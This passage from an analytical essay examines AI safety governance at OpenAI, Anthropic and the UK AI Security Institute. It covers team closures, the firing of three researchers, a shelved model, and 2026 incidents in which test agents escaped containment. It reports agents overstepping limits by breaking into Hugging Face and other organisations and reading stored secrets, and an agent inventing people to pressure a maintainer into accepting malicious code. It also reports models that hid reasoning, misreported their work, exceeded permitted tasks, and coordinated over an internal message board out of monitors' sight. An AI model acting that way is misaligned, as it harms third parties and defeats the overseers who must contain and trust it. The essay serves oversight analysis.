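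Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put more effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and AI's effects on society. OpenAI closed the team the same week, saying it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never received the computing power it was promised.

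This is better evidence of capture than most resignations provide, because OpenAI made a specific promise and closed the team within a year. Product teams needed the same chips, so they had something to gain. Outsiders don't know who turned down Leike's requests, or why. Refusals by the managers responsible for products would point to capture, but if chips were scarce everywhere and his team lost no more than others did, poor planning would explain the refusals just as well.

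Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left OpenAI. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity in the company to be free to criticise it later, which suggests that money was probably not his motive. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), also resigned, and OpenAI moved his team into other departments. Brundage wrote that no leading developer was ready for such systems, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

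### Who decided whether a model was safe enough

Superalignment did long-term research, while Preparedness was more responsible for judging individual models. OpenAI set up Preparedness in 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks, such as AI that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The team worked under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and changed leaders often.

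| Period | Who led the work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Until July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He joined a healthcare team as a self-described intern |
| From spring 2025 | Several teams shared it | OpenAI hired a new head from Anthropic |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself |
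| From the end of July 2026 | Separate leads for each kind of risk | They report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety |

OpenAI didn't publicly announce Mądry's move. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

When Candela left, OpenAI said it had brought all its safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. A spokesperson said Agarwal's work included judging evaluations and deciding which safeguards were necessary. A separate Safety and Security Committee advises the full board on critical decisions. When OpenAI created that committee in May 2024, its members included Altman and several executives whose work it would examine. By September the committee was more independent, because Altman had left it and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board,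 had become its chair.

The advisory group has less protection. Its members are employees, and the April 2025 version of the framework does not name them. Its leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation makes it hard for OpenAI to keep a compliant chair for decades, as a university could with the chair of its biosafety committee. But a chair who blocks a launch may soon be working for the people who wanted it. The much longer terms in the US Navy's nuclear programme make this problem less likely there.

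An unnamed former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety work was so compartmentalised that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. That sounds like structural secrecy, although one person's account cannot establish how common the experience was.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad overall that the company had updated the framework, but he pointed out that it had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models with extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson answered that the company's practices were still very rigorous and that such descriptions were not "very fair".

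In February 2026, OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, and moved its six or seven members to other parts of the company. Çıtak (2026) reports in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI called this routine restructuring and said the members would do similar work in their new roles. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became chief futurist. The team was set up partly to explain OpenAI's goals to the public and to staff, and Çıtak does not mention it having any power over releases, so its closure is weak evidence that safety staff lost authority.

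### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI describes new reporting lines in which research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

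The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, but differ over whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. OpenAI had described the work as spread across several teams as early as April 2025, so the change may be smaller than the word "disbanded" suggests. It matters more whether someone can consider all of a model's risks together and refuse to release it. Jain may be able to, but OpenAI's statement does not specify who sets the pay of Jain's staff or what happens when Jain and a product manager disagree.

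Several people who had held safety posts left that summer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI moved safety back into its research organisation. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* also lists Agarwal, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. OpenAI lost leaders outside safety too, including its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left in 2026, and one source told Axios that the company was clearing out leaders who had underperformed. Losing safety leaders may still have had different consequences from losing the others.

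### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He thought the practice began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Such optimism is reasonable only while mistakes are small enough to repair, and he argued that an irreversible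 loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a nuclear meltdown. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that his examples included the attack on Hugging Face and a "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent.

He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. The newsletter thezvi quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He said the need was new because AI systems had become far more dangerous in the previous six months.

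Brundage agreed with him, and regretted having helped to popularise iterative deployment. He still thought companies should learn from experience, but said the term had let them justify releasing products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the approach had been a massive success, and argued that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, developers would have learned this through iterative deployment. That is a fair defence where problems appear soon after release and developers can fix them. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because the models responsible had not been released and OpenAI learned about the danger from an accident during testing.

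OpenAI responded to the essay by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Even if this is true, Robinson could be right about the company's everyday habits. After all, NASA grounded the shuttle over a cracked fuel duct in the same years that it accepted damage to the O-rings.

His essay supports normalisation of deviance more than capture, because he blames an overconfident culture rather than a particular group. OpenAI's records could confirm or refute some of his claims. The company knows how many of its safety staff have worked in aviation or nuclear power, and which flaws it had found in each product before release.

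### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. The researchers say they had warned colleagues against new model designs that would make AI systems harder to understand or control.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible for people to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, the company began investigating a leak.

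The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Some of the chats, on the messaging app Signal, were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

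Each researcher reports a different explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that he was told OpenAI had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. He answered that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies doing. He had written a proposal asking developers to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI allowed him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

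Wang said that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and never removed it, though she had asked it to. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

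OpenAI said on 9 October that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said that using Signal wasn't approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. It denied that they had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it never fires people for doing so.

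OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, which rules they broke or whether it found the source of the article. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the researchers deny being the source. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because neither side can use deleted chats as evidence.

The researchers have no proof of OpenAI's motive either. Korbak believes the company fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Balesni first called the official reasons a pretext. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that he later said part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep". If it was, the firings would be an error rather than a sign of capture.

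Developers have good reasons to protect their model designs. Anthropic, which had recently agreed to give METR wide access, also told its staff not to share model designs. But according to the researchers' open letter, OpenAI had asked Korbak to work with outside investigators while it was still writing the rules for such work. Korbak now wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. With such rules, OpenAI could have said which one he broke without revealing secrets.

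Firing people without a public explanation can discourage others from speaking up, even if the reasons are good. Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. OpenAI had also fired two researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. An employee who knew of both cases might reasonably avoid contact with outside researchers, whatever OpenAI intended.

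Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside assessors. So far that has not happened. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards.

### Staff warnings in November 2026

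In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), staff who spoke to Axios that month described a wider disagreement at both companies over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted training to stop. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

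Two members of Congress responded to the article, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Sworn testimony would help, because all the sources were unnamed and Mills did not say how many came from each company. The article therefore can't show how widespread the fears were at OpenAI.

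Some of what the sources said also counts against capture. They said both companies had much stronger models than those they sold, but had not released them because they struggled to make them safe enough. Staff were voicing warnings in arguments about this inside the companies. The sources feared that executives would eventually choose profit, which is a prediction about future decisions.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

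OpenAI had already put safety ahead of one planned release. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. In internal tests, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking.

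Jain said that anything involving safety and alignment has a trade-off. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work honestly. OpenAI announced the cancellation just before its developer conference, and Anthropic released a new model the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. This suggests that production pressure does not always prevail at OpenAI, since the pressure to release was probably high at the time.

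There were other signs of restraint. In August, OpenAI had slowed work on the earlier Astra model because the model could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed it at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. No OpenAI model had reached that level before, and the framework required stronger safeguards for it. Later that month, the company paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round internet restrictions.

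The cancellation is strong evidence that a bad test result could still stop a release, but weaker evidence of safety staff's power over other decisions. Customers would quickly have noticed a model that exceeded its instructions and lied about its work, so product managers had their own reasons to hold it back. A harder test would be a danger most customers never see, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny that week. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks. The company also kept the underlying model for further training.

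By the end of November, OpenAI was asking for rules that would bind its competitors too. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that every developer should prove it has adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. One aim was to keep careful companies from losing business to less careful ones. OpenAI therefore acknowledged that competition could push developers to take too much risk.

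### Capture, reorganisation or integration?

Ordinary reorganisation explains a good deal of this history. OpenAI was growing fast and preparing to sell shares, and it replaced leaders in sales and operations as well as safety. It might have moved safety staff around without intending to weaken their work. Frequent moves can still do damage, because new managers may not know what their predecessors promised. The engineers who assessed *Columbia*'s wing had likewise only recently taken over the work. One could test this explanation by comparing how long safety leaders and other leaders stayed in their posts, and by checking whether unfinished safety work continued after each change.

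OpenAI has usually explained these changes as integration. It said it was moving Superalignment's researchers closer to the rest of its research, and it now has separate experts for each kind of risk. TNW reasonably argues that a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on, whereas a reviewer who works beside the engineers can learn of a problem early and help to fix it. But it is difficult for that reviewer to refuse something, especially if, like NASA's safety staff, the reviewer depends on the programme for money. Integration is safer if Jain, rather than the product teams, controls the reviewers' pay and promotion.

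Neither explanation rules out capture. A sensible reorganisation could still leave people who gain from quick releases in control of the checks on those releases. The undelivered computing power and the dropped test are signs of a shift away from safety, and the 2026 changes may have made reviewers more dependent on the teams they review. Weak capture is therefore possible, but it is unproven because the public record doesn't show who made these decisions or what they personally stood to gain. The cancelled release counts against strong capture, in which the checks would do more harm than good.

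The most useful record would list every safety objection to a model, who raised it, who decided on it, whether they upheld or overruled it, and what happened afterwards. If the safety teams had been captured, people with launch targets would overrule objections that threatened a launch and uphold those that were easy to satisfy. If the teams had been reorganised carelessly, more objections would go unanswered, especially after a change of manager. If integration worked as OpenAI intends, staff would raise objections earlier and engineers would settle more of them before the final review.

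Simply counting the objections that managers upheld would mislead. If they upheld 30 of 40, the other ten could still be the only ones that would have delayed a product. Few objections could mean that the models were safe or that staff had stopped complaining, just as a low count of rule breaches at Los Alamos did not prove that work there was careful. An auditor should therefore also speak privately to people who left or changed teams. Requests for computing power, with the amounts granted and the reasons for refusals, would show whether safety research lost computing power to products or whether every team was short of it.

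To assess the three dismissals, an auditor would need the investigation's findings and the policies in force at the time. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who had used Signal to talk to outsiders. If it punished only those who had pressed for more outside scrutiny, its denial of retaliation would be much harder to believe.

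## The 2026 evaluation incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each found that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during its safety tests. The tests measured how well a model could carry out cyberattacks, so all three had switched off safeguards that customers' versions normally have. Safety then depended on containing the agents and monitoring them, and none did both well.

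### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. On 12 May, an agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that staff had several chances to intervene before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

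| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | No effective response followed |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a scan of the internal network to a cyberattack test whose agents were using the message board | They advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | They took it offline and rebuilt it |
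| 7 July | Responders had blocked the flaw they knew about, but their leaders did not know about the message board | Cyberattack tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not noticed that its agents were online again | Tests continued while agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

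The team that noticed the problem in late May had already seen agents communicating and agents getting online. OpenAI's account doesn't identify the team or indicate whether it could have stopped the work. Lemieux and Abouzeid write in one place that the team's escalation did not lead to an adequate response, and in another that nobody escalated the signals. If the team told a manager, then somebody misjudged the warning, but if it told no one, the people who could have acted may never have heard about the problem.

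The on-call staff knew more on 27 June, but still not enough. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and according to OpenAI, responders discovered this only on 5 July. The alert may also have been easy to dismiss because a cyberattack test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. How harshly to judge the advice depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, which only OpenAI knows.

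It is also unclear who had stop authority, the recognised power to halt work until a safety concern is settled. The on-call staff "advised", but OpenAI does not say who made the decision. It has since promised to clarify who may pause work after such an incident and who may approve a restart, which suggests that people were unsure before.

By 5 July, OpenAI was treating the problem as a software flaw. Responders removed a login that many agents shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it, which is the kind of structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA.

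The repair seemed to work at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt system failed. OpenAI restarted the tests the next day, but did not state in its public account who approved the restart. Agents were online again through a different flaw just after midnight on 8 July, and had a new message board that afternoon.

The delay since May may have made the agents harder to contain, whereas NASA's engineers did not make the O-rings more prone to erosion by tolerating the damage. The agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. The company later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that such probing became more common during one of the model's training runs.

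Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert two days later led OpenAI to identify its own agents as responsible. Between that alert and the first attempts to stop the test, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

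Hugging Face had trouble with warnings too. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite its investigators, who found that its security system had linked the first signs of an attack but did not rate them as critical or alert the on-call team.

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Most of this history rests on OpenAI's own account. Outside researchers spent six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they studied the agents' behaviour rather than managers' decisions.

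### Two employees ask for better monitoring

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about monitoring months before the attack, according to a New York Times article of 29 September that DT Next republished. The newspaper saw messages in which they worried that OpenAI was not watching its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

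Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster, and said it had slowed some development. The article quotes no denial of the exchange with the two employees. It discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

OpenAI's own findings suggest that the employees were right about monitoring. The company now uses a system that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and says this system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on agents that wrote code for its staff, and it did not monitor the reasoning of agents in these tests.

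The exchange is also the most direct evidence of production pressure in the case, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The same tests did cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a model built for customers, so a release deadline could explain why executives did not want to delay testing to add monitoring. The deadline is a less obvious reason for on-call staff to let a run continue on 27 June.

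To establish capture, one would need to know who answered the emails and whether they were responsible for the release date. The article reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, but not that either of them wrote the replies. If the people who had to deliver the models on time also decided how closely to monitor the tests, OpenAI had the same conflict of interest as the shuttle programme.

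Outsiders who reported security flaws also complained about how they were treated. In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths to show it. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Pusateri said the company had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported.

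### Anthropic's misunderstanding with its partner

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own. It stopped all its cyberattack evaluations that day and reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

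The April incident had gone undetected for about three months. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, the earliest, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, yet it also says that neither knew about the faulty configuration. These explanations differ slightly. Irregular might have left the connection open because it thought Anthropic wanted it, or somebody might have set up the environment incorrectly and nobody checked.

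Anthropic relied on an untested belief about its partner's work. It acknowledges that checking every possible connection beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have revealed the problem. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had depended largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and only after the tests had run. According to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular said that recent discoveries showed the need for rigorous testing, and it promised a white paper. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

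In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they said they believed. The revised explanation puts more of the blame on Anthropic's training. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish it if the company had grown comfortable with such failures.

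In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not told him whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, or who was supposed to review the network logs. He also doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His question about the logs is important because Anthropic needs someone to read them if nobody did, but hiring more reviewers may not help if somebody read them and dismissed what they saw.

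### AISI leaves the internet on

AISI gave its agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do with the same tools, so the agents did not have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs, ten of which included actions that AISI had not authorised. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

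On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They and the testing team ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, but general security monitoring had caught the problem only after the agents had acted, in some cases as early as 25 July.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It already used tighter network controls in all its other evaluations. It had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving real people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In effect, it relied on the developers' training to make their models behave acceptably. The programmer Simon Willison found the agents' attacks on real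 targets "entirely unsurprising" given how AISI had set up the test.

The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI had disclosed its incident on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. That disclosure was a warning about what agents might do once online, even if AISI could reasonably have thought that a break-out from a sealed environment had little bearing on a test with open access.

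AISI sells no models and had no launch to protect, so commercial pressure can't explain its mistake. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it wanted a realistic measurement. The people who design such tests may worry more about underestimating a model than about what it could do to strangers during the test. If so, the failures at all three organisations were partly due to a shared professional blind spot, even if a deadline made OpenAI's worse.

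OpenAI also made mistaken assumptions about its environment. It had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet, but it let them use a shared service that could reach the internet. Some of its tasks may also have been impossible to finish legitimately, which would have given agents more reason to look for another way. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

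### Is this normalisation of deviance?

Lemieux and Abouzeid compare all three organisations but treat normalisation of deviance only as a hypothesis, because one episode per organisation cannot show repeated acceptance of deviations and the public record contains no long history of decisions. They are more confident that OpenAI went through an incubation period, in which warnings accumulate before anyone understands them. It lasted about seven weeks, from the first request on the message board to the outage in July.

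Normalisation requires more than a series of mistakes, so OpenAI's single episode does not qualify just because it contained several decisions. Work continued after the observations in late May, the alert on 27 June and the repair in July. At NASA, each safe flight became a reason to accept the next, but the leaders in charge on 7 July could hardly have grown used to a message board they did not know about. The advice of 27 June is a more likely example of normalisation, if the on-call staff let the run continue because earlier alerts had come to nothing. Their records from previous months could show whether that was the reason.

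The label fits a less publicised problem in Anthropic's training better than it fits the open connection, which the company says nobody knew about. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged tasks that rewarded cheating or did not work, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened. Reviewers who had seen many false alarms could come to expect them, much as NASA's managers came to expect damage.

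Like NASA, AISI knowingly kept accepting a risk. However, open internet access was standard in its cyber tests, so AISI was not departing from its own standard. The rule stayed the same while the models became more dangerous, and stricter enforcement would not have helped. AISI needed something to make it reconsider the rule, such as a requirement to justify internet access again for each more capable model.

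### Pauses and repairs

AISI now plans to require a specific justification for internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also intends to have METR review the incident.

Anthropic paused outside cyberattack tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own internal tests. It also paused higher-risk training for several weeks, and some of that training was still on hold at the end of August. Outside testers of models with reduced safeguards must now verify that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, unless they and Anthropic have agreed to allow internet access. They must also tell the model explicitly what is off limits and end any run that goes out of bounds.

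Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April, not in response to the incidents. Also in April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and withdrew more than 10 per cent of them until it had fixed their faults. Both steps show that the company would delay other work for safety before any public scandal. But the security effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners, which is where the break-ins happened.

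Anthropic has tested some of its repairs against the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's argument that the model was in a simulation. When Anthropic recreated that case, two newer models still took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of attempts, compared with roughly 80 per cent for the original model. These are the company's own tests of failures it already understood, so they are weak evidence about new ones.

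OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Four days later it found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Under its main new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, work had continued because nobody thought stopping was required. Staff now have to prove the case for continuing, a requirement that NASA had lost before *Challenger*.

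On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's detection time had improved from weeks to minutes, but stopping the run still took far longer than the 30 minutes the company had set for severe alerts. The company said it would revise its procedures.

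OpenAI also found similar cases that its monitor had rated as less serious than they were. Some alerts had been treated as failed escapes because the agent did not get the information it was seeking, even though it had contacted outside services. This judged safety by the outcome, as NASA did when a damaged shuttle returned safely. OpenAI reacted differently from NASA, though, by pausing training of its most capable models over an escape much smaller than the one in July, which counts against the idea that it had come to regard escapes as routine.

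During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that training restarted on 1 October with stored copies of web pages instead of live access.

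Earlier incidents were still coming to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, Mediafax reports. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

Outside checks of the repairs have been limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

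## Anthropic's pause commitment and its revision

The companies that paused work after the 2026 incidents decided to do so at the time. Anthropic had gone further in 2023 by promising in advance to stop if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It replaced most of that promise in February 2026. Both texts are published, so critics can compare them instead of relying on what former staff remember.

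### The promise of 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published version 1.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It called the policy a public commitment to a concrete framework that would change over time. The policy covered catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models.

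Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* singled out the company's promise to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the commitment in the same way. If Anthropic had found that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its filters against such requests weren't ready, it would have had to stop training the model or hold back its release until the filters were ready.

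In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but the commitment had never been absolute. In version 1.0, Anthropic said it might substantially loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, version 2.0 added a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

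### When Anthropic would pause now

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Four smaller revisions followed, the last of them version 3.4 on 8 July. Version 3.4 (2026) requires Anthropic to delay only if a "highly capable" model is involved and its competitors are in a particular position.

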